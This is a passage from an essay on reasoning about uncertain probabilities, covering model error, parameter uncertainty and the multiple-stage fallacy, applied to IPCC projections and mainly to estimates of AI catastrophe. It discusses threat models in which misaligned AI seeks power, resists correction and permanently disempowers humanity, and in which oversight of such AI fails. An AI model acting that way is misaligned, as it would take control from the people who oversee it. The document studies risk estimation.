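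The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, allowed for model error in its 2013 report. For global temperature late in this century, it took the range covering the middle 90% of model results but called it only "likely", which in IPCC language means a probability of at least 66%. Under the highest emissions scenario, this range was 2.6 to 4.8 °C above the 1986–2005 average.

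The IPCC's adjustment does not determine the chance that the models are inadequate or the chance that the range would contain the outcome if they are. Suppose the range has a 90% chance of containing the outcome if the models are adequate, and the IPCC's overall probability is exactly 66%. If inadequate models would never give a range containing the outcome, the chance that they are inadequate must be 27%. If they would give such a range half the time, that chance must be 60%. The adjustment also does not specify how much of the remaining probability lies above the range and how much below, which matters to anyone preparing for extreme warming.

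In *Variations on Reliability* (2014), Leonard Smith and Arthur Petersen asked scientists who publish model-based probabilities to also state the probability of a "big surprise", meaning that something the models cannot reproduce turns out to have important consequences. One of their main concerns was a set of official British climate projections that gave detailed local probabilities for late in the century. A town planner could easily take these as probabilities about the real climate, but they hold only if the models are good enough for that purpose.

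A planner could use a stated probability of a big surprise as the chance that the model is wrong, but would still need a fallback. If the sea-level projections are wrong, the right height for a sea wall depends on how far the water might then rise. The IPCC's 2021 report gives a partial answer for very high emissions. Its likely range for the rise in average sea level by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres, but it adds that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" because scientists do not understand the ice sheets well enough. It gives no probability for such a rise.

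## Whether allowing for error raises or lowers the estimate

An analyst who can't settle on a single fallback can sometimes still tell whether allowing for a flaw will raise the estimate or lower it. The rearranged formula from earlier gives the change:

mixed estimate − model estimate = P(flawed) × (fallback − model estimate).

Allowing for error raises the estimate if the fallback is higher than the model's estimate and lowers it if the fallback is lower. A higher chance that the model is flawed makes the change larger but cannot reverse its direction. So two people who disagree about how reliable the model is will still agree on the direction of the change if they agree on the fallback.

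### How far the estimate can move

The table assumes a 30% chance of a flaw, which is far higher than the error rates for physics but might suit a speculative forecast. The last two columns give the mixed estimate for fallbacks of 0 and 1, the lowest and highest possible values.

| Model estimate | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 90% | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.3% | 27% | 0.7 in a billion | 30% |
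| 5% | 3.8% | 30.5% | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 35.3% | 62% | 35% | 65% |
| 95% | 66.8% | 93.5% | 66.5% | 96.5% |

A fallback of either 1% or 90% raises an estimate of one in a billion and lowers an estimate of 95%. For estimates between 1% and 90%, the direction depends on which fallback the analyst chooses.

If a model has a 30% chance of being flawed, allowing for error can lower its estimate of 5% by at most 1.5 percentage points, to 3.5%, but can raise it by up to 28.5 points, to 33.5%. In general, the largest possible fall is P(flawed) × model estimate, and the largest possible rise is P(flawed) × (1 − model estimate). For an estimate of 5%, the largest possible rise is 19 times the largest possible fall, whatever the chance of a flaw.

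At 95% the figures are reversed, because a 95% chance that X happens is a 5% chance that it does not. Ord and colleagues point out this symmetry and say that only their focus on very unlikely events breaks it. Allowing for error can only lower a model estimate of 100%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and confidently accuses a suspect. The probability of guilt is at least 80%, but the testimony doesn't show how much higher it should be.

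Allowing for error lowers the estimate whenever the fallback is below it, even if the estimate has more room to rise than to fall. For example, giving 30% weight to a fallback of 2% lowers a model estimate of 5% to 4.1%. The extra room to rise matters when the analyst is unsure of the fallback, because a small chance of a high value can outweigh a large chance of a low one. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the right fallback is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 60%. The average fallback is 6.9%, which is above the model estimate, so with the same weight the mixed estimate rises to about 5.6%.

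### Could the error go either way?

A natural objection is that a flawed argument may have overstated the risk just as easily as understated it. Doubt about the argument would then make the estimate less certain without making it higher. Ord and colleagues accept this for risk estimates in general. Their reply is that they are discussing extremely low model estimates, and practically any fallback is higher than those. (The preprint of their paper has a misprint at this point. It refers to P(X | A), the model estimate, where the sentence makes sense only for P(X | ¬A), the fallback.)

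Even if overstatement and understatement are equally likely, they need not cancel. Suppose a flawed risk estimate of one in a billion is equally likely to be a thousand times too high or too low. The right figure is then either one in a trillion or one in a million. These average about one in two million, 500 times the original estimate. The average is higher because a correction can lower the estimate by at most one in a billion but can raise it by far more.

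When a model's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the effect of allowing for error depends on whether the error is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If the model estimates 5% and the right figure is equally likely to be four points higher or four points lower, the average of 9% and 1% is still 5%. If the right figure is equally likely to be three times as high or a third as high, the average of 15% and 1.7% is 8.3%.

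Alexander considers the same objection to his election example. A bug in the forecasters' program might mean that the incumbent's chances were even better than the reported 999,999,999 in a billion. He replies that a flaw should move a person back towards the 50% they started from. He argues that if the same figure had come from someone who hallucinated an angel announcing it, nobody would accept it on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

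Alexander's reply covers moderate estimates, unlike the one from Ord and colleagues. But it requires knowing what probability a person assigned before they saw the argument. If an argument for 5% turns out to be worthless, a person who started at 20% should raise their estimate, and one who started at 1% should lower it.

### Corrections in both directions

A model of AI catastrophe shows how corrections to a moderate estimate can point both ways. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, classify the ways in which humanity might survive the development of AI. There are four:

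- Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

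Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, argues that this figure could be wrong in either direction. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI has safe goals. If half of the methods of oversight depend on AI with safe goals, that half is useless once the third safeguard has failed. Grossi therefore lowers the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 25%, which raises the probability of catastrophe to 9.4%. If instead a third of the methods depend on safe AI and another third on a successful ban, the probability rises to 10.4%.

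There may also be ways to survive that nobody has listed. Adding one with a 50% chance of failing halves the probability of catastrophe to 3.1%, and adding four such ways lowers it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that no particular number, or even a range, is justified for these unknown possibilities.

If Grossi's four figures were equally likely to be the right correction, the fallback would be their average, 5.8%. This is slightly below the original 6.25%, so the mixed estimate would fall slightly. Giving the two higher figures more weight would make the mixed estimate rise. Grossi offers no reason to weight the figures equally, and the list omits other possible flaws, so the calculation does not establish whether the estimate should rise or fall. It shows that this may remain unclear even with a list of specific flaws when the model's estimate is moderate.

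### Doubt about the inputs

Grossi argues that 50% is the wrong value for the probability that oversight fails given that the other safeguards have failed. The model already includes this probability, so the argument does not change the model's structure. Doubt about the value is parameter uncertainty, which affects P(X | sound), while the fallback applies if the model itself is inadequate.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist writing as Froolow, appeared to show that allowing for parameter uncertainty greatly lowers the estimated risk of AI catastrophe. Its headline estimate for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, awarded the essay a $25,000 third prize in its AI Worldviews Contest.

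Froolow adapted a 2021 decomposition by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps. Carlsmith's own probabilities multiplied to about 5%. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. The average answers for the steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

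Froolow then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. One very low answer is enough to make a product low, because the other answers cannot exceed 100%. Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

### Why the median falls and the mean does not

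The effect in the simulation is real, but it does not lower the probability of catastrophe. For example, if a decomposition has only two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, then the average for each step is 50% and the product of the averages is 25%.

If the two are independent, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4 = 25%, the same as without the uncertainty, because the one high product offsets the three low ones.

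The general rule for two uncertain quantities x and y is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E stands for the mean. The covariance, cov(x, y), measures whether x and y tend to be high together. It is zero if they are independent. In that case, spreading out the inputs without changing their means leaves the mean of the product unchanged.

If x and y tend to be high together, the covariance is positive and the mean of the product rises. If both steps in the example are at 10% or both are at 90%, with equal probability, the product is either 1% or 81%, and its mean is 41%. This is 16 points above 25%, the product of the two means, and the covariance accounts for the difference.

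The effects are larger with more steps. In the next table, catastrophe requires six steps, each with an average probability of 60%. In the lower rows, each step is equally likely to have either of the two probabilities shown.

| Probability of each step | Median, if independent | Mean, if independent | Mean, if all six are high or low together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 40% or 80% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 13.3% |
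| 20% or 100% | 0.8% | 4.7% | 50% |

The right model estimate is the mean across the possible parameter values, by the same averaging rule that applies to doubts about the chance of a flaw. Parameter uncertainty therefore does not change the model estimate if the inputs are independent and their means stay the same, but it tends to raise the estimate if the inputs are positively correlated.

Froolow's survey follows the same pattern. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 simulated products was 9.65%. In reply to a reader, Froolow also multiplied the ordinary means of the answers to each step and got 9.74%, so the simulation had left the mean practically unchanged. The 1.6% is a different kind of average of the same products, and the 18.7% came from taking that kind of average for each step and then multiplying.

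Respondents who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others, and the simulation removed this correlation by mixing different people's answers. When Froolow instead multiplied each person's own six answers, the mean of the results was about 17.3%, close to double the simulated figure. Froolow thought the correlations too weak to change the main conclusion about low-risk worlds, but they have a large effect on the mean.

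### What the 1.6% measures

Froolow's 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, which can then be converted back into a probability. This average tends to be further from 50% than the ordinary mean, so it gave a higher figure when Froolow applied it to the separate steps (18.7% instead of 9.74%) and a lower one when he applied it to the simulated products (1.6% instead of 9.65%).

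Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected to geometric averaging with an example about two coins. A fair coin determines whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. The second coin's overall chance of heads is 50%, the ordinary mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the probabilities of heads and tails would not add up to 100%.

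This example does not refute Froolow's figure, because the geometric mean of the *odds* correctly gives 50%. But that method also gives the wrong answer when the possible values aren't symmetric around 50%. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The overall probability is 10.05%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.6%. Someone who relied on the lower figure might charge $1.60 for a bet that pays $100 if the event happens, and would lose $8.45 per bet on average.

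Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds for combining different people's predictions of the same event. That method suits Froolow's simulated products poorly, because they are random mixtures of answers and no respondent gave the mixtures as forecasts.

Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord about the apparent absence of alien civilisations. They were estimating the probability that no other civilisations exist, which can be read from the low end of the distribution. If there is a 50% chance of ten billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average is five billion, but finding none would not be surprising. In the AI case, the uncertain quantity is itself the probability of the event, so a 50% chance that the risk is 20% contributes ten percentage points to the overall risk, however low the risk is in the other half of cases.

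Froolow has a stronger case that the spread matters for decisions. In a reply to a reader, Froolow imagined a house with a 50% yearly chance of fire if a certain bad electrician did the wiring, and a 1% chance otherwise. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. Similarly, Froolow argues in the essay that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. This is good advice whether the overall probability is 2% or 10%.

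### When survival is the chain

The median risk falls in Froolow's simulation because catastrophe requires every step to happen. Suppose instead that humanity survives only if two safeguards both work. If each has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If each is instead equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of working, and these chances are independent, there are four equally likely cases, with survival probabilities of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median risk rises to 91%, while the mean risk stays at 75%.

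Uncertainty about the inputs has therefore *raised* the median risk from 75% to 91%. If the lower median in the first example meant that the world was safer, the higher median here would mean that it was more dangerous. Uncertainty did not change the mean in either example.

The median moves the other way only in a model built on a different claim about the world, namely that several things must go right for humanity to survive. Merely rewording Carlsmith's argument, by replacing "this step happens" with "this step does not happen" throughout, would leave every simulated risk unchanged.

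### From the inputs back to the formula

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* deals only with uncertainty about the model's parameters, and Froolow acknowledges that its results depend on the model's structure. Its 1.6% estimate therefore doesn't include a fallback for the case that the model is wrong, and a reader who doubts the model's six steps still has to allow for that case.

Using the wrong average for the model estimate can reverse the direction of the correction. With a 30% chance of a flaw and a fallback of 5%, a model estimate of 9.7% falls to 8.3%, while an estimate of 1.6% rises to 2.6%.

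## How a decomposition of AI catastrophe can be flawed

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six steps by which AI systems that people can no longer control might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Froolow later adapted these steps. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

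Each premise has a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The last two columns of the table follow from those probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | All premises so far are true | This is the first false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
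| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

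The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises is about 5%, but he describes the numbers as unstable. With low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell which premises he had come to think more likely.

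### A false premise is not a flaw

Suppose that by 2070 companies can build APS systems but have little reason to, because more specialised software does the same work. Premise 2 is then false, but the estimate may still have been good. It gave this outcome a probability of 13% and counted it as a future without this kind of catastrophe. Unlike a deductive argument, the model estimate already includes the chance that each premise is false.

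Treating doubt about a premise as a chance that the model is flawed leads to double counting. A reader who doubts that APS systems are feasible might therefore set the chance of a flaw at 35% and the fallback to zero. The mixed estimate would be 0.65 × 5.1%, or 3.3%. But the 5.1% already includes a factor of 0.65 for feasibility, so the reader has applied the same doubt twice. Someone who thinks premise 3 has a probability of 20% instead of 40% should change the model estimate, not the chance of a flaw.

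The decomposition is flawed if a catastrophe can happen even when one of the premises is false. It is also flawed if its numbers are not the conditional probabilities that the multiplication requires.

### Omitted routes

Multiplying the six numbers gives the probability that all six premises are true. The probability of catastrophe has a second part:

P(X) = P(X and all six premises true) + P(X and at least one premise false).

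*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates existential outcomes that involve a specified AI catastrophe from those that happen without one, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. An analyst may leave out the term for the second group only by explicitly assuming it is zero.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes two routes from the start. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the probability that it then takes over. After a takeover, disaster follows if the AI is misaligned (p₃), or if it is aligned but does not accept correction (p₄). The total is

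p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities were 50%, the first route would contribute 12.5% and the second 6.25%. An analyst who listed only the first would miss a third of the risk.

If the six probabilities are right, including an omitted route to catastrophe can only raise the estimate, so the product is a lower bound. Carlsmith says so and gives examples. People might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though deploying it did not look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases.

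In an online discussion of the report, he gave the objection more weight. He argued that almost any catastrophe of this kind would make premises 4 to 6 true, and that premise 1 is easy to satisfy. So if the catastrophe happens even though a premise is false, the false premise is most likely 2 or 3. He did not think such cases made up more than about half of the risk.

If omitted routes make up a share *s* of the total risk, then

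total risk = product / (1 − *s*).

If omitted routes to catastrophe account for half of the total risk, the estimate doubles from 5.1% to 10.3%. Adding one or two percentage points to the estimate means assuming that they account for only 16% to 28% of the total. For the total to reach 15%, they would have to account for about two thirds of it.

Carlsmith's limit of one half covers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI seeks power. Carlsmith deliberately left out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. Whether these count as omitted routes depends on what X is. They don't affect the probability of an AI takeover, but anyone who quotes 5% as the probability of *any* AI catastrophe has left them out. The talk *Will AI end everything?* similarly warns that its argument covers only the scenario in which bad AI agents control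 the future, so listeners who want an overall estimate have to consider the other scenarios too.

One forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave its six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. The same reviewer put the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, so on these figures, routes outside the six premises contribute 5 to 10 percentage points. Disagreement about the premises has a much larger effect, accounting for the whole difference between Carlsmith's 5% and the reviewer's 30%.

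### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, which multiplies to 1.6%.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast to illustrate a way of making almost anything look improbable. The fallacy has three parts:

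- People do not adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for the success of earlier ones.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so each stage they add lowers the product.

Yudkowsky thought the first mistake was the main one in Silver's case. By the time he wrote, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. By Silver's numbers, Trump's chance of passing the last two stages should have been only 25%.

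Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. The overall chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, as in Silver's forecast. Each success is evidence that the candidate is strong, so it raises the chance of passing the next stage.

| Stage | Chance of passing, given earlier successes | Chance of getting this far | The same, if every stage stays at 50% |
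|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% | 1.6% |

The candidate has an 11% chance of passing all six stages, seven times the 1.6% from multiplying six 50% chances together. After passing the first four, the candidate has a 72% chance of passing the last two.

One surprising result does not prove that 2% was a bad forecast, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015. The market price also reflected other campaign news, not just Trump's survival of four stages. But it is hard to defend a 50% chance of passing the last stage if Trump has passed the first five.

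Carlsmith states each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, and he says that premises 2 and 3 make premise 4 much more likely. He also warns that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, because it may be difficult to imagine learning that the earlier ones are true. A common cause could link several premises. For example, if AI capabilities tend to arrive in sudden jumps, alignment is harder (premise 3) and people have less time to stop a system that seeks power (premise 5). If proper conditioning raised the probability of premise 5 from 40% to 60%, the product of the premises' probabilities would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%.

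Conditioning on the earlier premises should also change whom a forecaster trusts. If the first four premises have come true, the people who expected catastrophe have been right four times, and a forecaster who doubted each premise has reason to give those people's opinion on the fifth more weight. This is hard to do in advance, because a forecaster doesn't learn how other people reason by assuming that their predictions came true.

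### Vague and overlapping premises

Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. Two people can both give 80% to "strong incentives" and mean different things by it. He replies that one person can keep a single interpretation in mind throughout, and that the conclusion, permanent disempowerment by 2070, is less ambiguous than the premises. This reply works for an individual's estimate but helps less with a survey like Froolow's, whose respondents may have understood the steps differently from one another.

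Premises can also be so precise that they exclude relevant scenarios. If someone treated the $1 trillion in premise 4 as a strict threshold, a takeover that did little damage until it succeeded might not count, and the decomposition would then omit that route to catastrophe.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere says he is uneasy about arguments for AI risk partly because they use chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. Imperfect concepts are more of a problem in a chain than in a single claim, because a term's meaning can shift slightly between steps. In Carlsmith's argument, the systems that people have an incentive to build in premise 2 must be the same kind that seek power in premise 4. If "APS system" means a mildly agentic program in one premise and a long-term strategist in the other, each probability may be reasonable on its own, but their product is meaningless.

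Premises can also overlap. Under premise 3, Carlsmith mentions regulation, liability and public backlash as reasons why developers may not want to deploy a questionable system. Under premise 4, he mentions regulation again, along with market pressure, as a reason why developers would avoid very damaging failures. Regulation can legitimately count under both premises, since it might fail to prevent a deployment and still limit the damage. But premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true, and in that case regulation has already proved weaker than one might have hoped.

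Suppose regulation has a 30% chance of preventing disaster, and an analyst lowers the probability of each of the two premises by 30% to account for this. This multiplies the estimate by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 instead of 0.7, which makes it 30% too low.

### How the number of steps matters

Splitting a step into smaller ones should leave the product unchanged. If a step has a probability of 80% and an analyst divides it into two equally likely parts, each part needs a conditional probability of about 89%, because 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8. Four parts would need about 95% each. Many people hesitate to give such high numbers, especially if they have read about overconfidence. If they give each part 80% as well, the result depends mostly on how finely they have divided the argument:

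| Number of steps at 80% each | Product |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.5% |

Yudkowsky notes that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. He put Trump's last two stages at roughly 90% and 80%, and said these estimates would have sounded overconfident without a prediction market to support them.

To check for this bias, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (35%), and the misaligned ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. He also wrote versions whose premises describe things going well, and these gave about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

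The agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because Carlsmith already knew the answer from the six-premise version and had tried to make his probabilities consistent. He doubts that the exercise removed much bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give the two versions to separate groups of people who had seen neither.

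### Disaster or success as the chain

Nate Soares, who has written with Yudkowsky about AI risk, objected that Carlsmith's argument is *conjunctive*, meaning that it treats catastrophe as requiring many conditions to all be true. He suggested that a *disjunctive* argument may be more natural, in which catastrophe could happen in many separate ways and any one of them is enough. The choice affects whether catastrophe or its absence looks like the default.

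The reviewer who arrived at 30% made a related point with an analogy to strategy board games, in which good players look for positions from which they would almost certainly win. For humanity, such a position would have to ensure that nobody ever deploys AI that disempowers people. A reader of the six premises may instead imagine one dangerous system and ask how likely it is to succeed, which makes it easy to forget how many developers have to avoid the same mistake. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

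The wording of the premises already allows for many developers. Premise 4 is about whether *some* deployed systems seek power, and premise 5 is about their combined effect. The objection therefore concerns how people choose their probabilities, and readers can meet it by considering all the developers, without changing the premises. Carlsmith agreed with the reviewer that it is important to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that seek power. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future more broadly would involve too many other matters, such as misuse of aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI.

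Nuño Sempere finds it unclear how conjunctive AI catastrophe is. Rewording the premises can't settle this, since it leaves the claim about the world unchanged. Someone who thinks catastrophe could easily happen even if premise 2 or 3 is false is in effect saying that the routes omitted from the decomposition have a lot of probability.

### The case for multiplying stages

Yudkowsky recommended never using this style of reasoning. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Kaufman, posting as jefftk (2016), replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

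Kaufman pointed out that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. He had left out alternative routes because he thought them negligible. For instance, he put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body, rather than scanning and simulating the brain, below 0.1%. He accepted part of the criticism about middling probabilities. His first version had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He was not a motivated sceptic, since he had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

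Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses often estimate what share of people will complete a process, such as buying something online, by estimating the share who complete each step. He said these estimates are far better than guessing the final share directly. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in a comment quoted below Yudkowsky's post that the top forecasters used stages all the time.

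These examples show that people can use the method well when they have data on each step and learn quickly how their forecasts turned out. A business can watch thousands of customers go through the same process. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record. Even Kaufman thinks these predictions should be taken less seriously because it is hard to imagine that earlier steps have succeeded.

But Carlsmith notes that someone making a single overall guess can overlook how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true, and that some outcomes really do require many steps. Showing that decomposition has a bias therefore does not show that a single overall guess is better.

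An analyst can also make the opposite mistake, listing many routes to disaster and slightly overestimating each, so that disaster seems almost inevitable. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one leads to disaster. If the right figure for each is 2%, that chance is only 18%. People rarely write this calculation out. More often they say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the reader to guess the total.

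Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example of a chain of survival steps that has this effect. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity must survive it every year. Someone who knows nothing in particular about the year 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable. Using 99% for each of the hundred years gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

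### A five-stage estimate of 2.6%

Harms used this example in a 2026 dispute with a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and thought they were far too certain of disaster. The review listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI and estimated the chance that each would prevent it if the others failed.

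| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training fails | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses alarm people, who shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

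Bentham's Bulldog called even this risk "totally fucking insane" and wanted the world to do much more about it. The blogger also denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since each probability was conditional on the other safeguards having failed.

Harms argued that saying so is not enough, and the last stage supports his argument. The blogger chose the 20% partly because the AI might need to run experiments it could not hide. But by that stage, people have already failed to notice the danger or to stop it, so Harms asks why it would matter if the AI had to experiment in front of them.

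He also complained that the second and third stages rely on some of the same evidence. The blogger hoped that better methods would include more reinforcement learning, but in the third stage that kind of training has already failed to make AI safe. Together the two stages give a 91% chance that some form of alignment works. If the third stage had only a 40% chance of success once the second had failed, the final figure would double to 5.2%.

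Harms used the blogger's own method to challenge the estimate for the fourth stage. For a near-miss to save humanity, the AI must do something frightening, people must notice, they must unite against it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of all five is 33%, well below the blogger's 60%. Using 33% would raise the final estimate to 4.4%. This calculation has the same weakness as any other chain, because people who have noticed a frightening AI and united against it may be much more than 80% likely to succeed at the remaining steps.

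The number of stages also affects the estimate. Bentham's Bulldog suggested that someone who distrusts detailed reasoning about AI could put 50% on each of the five stages, which gives 3.1%. This gives little independent support for 2.6%, because it depends almost entirely on there being five stages. Harms would prefer two stages, which are whether humanity builds superintelligence and whether things go badly if it does. With 50% on each of those, the risk is 25%. With ten stages at 50% each, it would be 0.1%.

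In the two-stage version, the blogger's numbers imply a 97.1% chance that all goes well if someone builds superintelligence. Harms considers anyone who puts the risk in that case below 5% "either overconfident or uninformed". He doesn't derive the 5% from anything, and adopting it would raise the blogger's overall estimate only to 4.5%. Still, a reader can examine the 97.1% directly, which is harder when it is spread over four stages.

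The largest correction comes from routes to catastrophe that the decomposition omits. Harms lists several: people could misuse an AI that obeys them, a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all others were safe, and humans could gradually lose power to AI through economic competition. He adds that nobody should assume the list is complete. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimated about an 8% chance that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If that risk does not overlap with the 2.6% from the five stages, the total is about 10.6%, and the five stages cover about a quarter of it. The 2.6% is an estimate for catastrophe from misalignment, so a reader who takes it as the risk from AI as a whole is using the wrong X.

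Grossi's point about unlisted ways to survive applies here too. Bentham's Bulldog considered adding a factor for the chance that humanity survives for a reason nobody has thought of, but decided against it. A 20% chance of such a reason would have lowered the estimate from 2.6% to 2.1%. Carlsmith's premises need no such factor, because the 40% for premise 5 is meant to allow for everything that might stop a takeover at that point, including things nobody has listed.

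## Which fallback fits AI catastrophe

A reader who thinks Carlsmith's six-premise argument may be flawed needs to estimate the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. People have proposed values from nearly zero to more than 90%, based on history, financial markets, forecasting tournaments, expert surveys and general arguments about new technology.

### Counting one argument twice

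The fallback has to be the probability a person should assign to catastrophe after learning that the decomposition has failed. Most published opinions about AI risk don't meet this condition, because the people who hold them have not set the argument aside. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% may do so because of premises very like Carlsmith's. Using that 10% as the fallback would then mean relying on the argument in the case where it is supposed to have failed.

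Suppose the model estimate is 5%, the chance of a flaw is 30% and the right fallback is 1%. The mixed estimate is then 3.8%. A colleague who reasons in the same way will also announce 3.8%. Someone who takes the colleague's figure as the fallback gets

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 3.8% = 4.6%,

which is the right answer for a 9% chance of a flaw, not 30%. The argument has counted once as the model and again inside the colleague's opinion.

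An overall estimate is still useful if its author explains how much of it comes from the argument. The formula can then be solved for the fallback:

fallback = (overall estimate − P(sound) × model estimate) / P(flawed).

If a forecaster's overall estimate is 12%, and they give half the weight to an argument that implies 20%, their fallback is (12% − 0.5 × 20%) / 0.5, or 4%. Forecasters rarely publish these details, so a reader usually has to guess what they would estimate without the argument.

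An analyst can also count the same doubt twice. Bentham's Bulldog defended a low estimate partly by taking "the outside view on each step", judging each step by general experience instead of its details. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms objects that splitting a question into stages is already a detailed, inside view, and that it makes no sense to switch to general experience partway through. Suppose an analyst thinks each of five steps is 90% likely, which gives 59% for all five. Moving each step halfway towards 50% lowers the product to 17%. Adjusting the 59% once, for a 30% chance that the analysis is flawed and a fallback of 5%, would lower it only to 43%.

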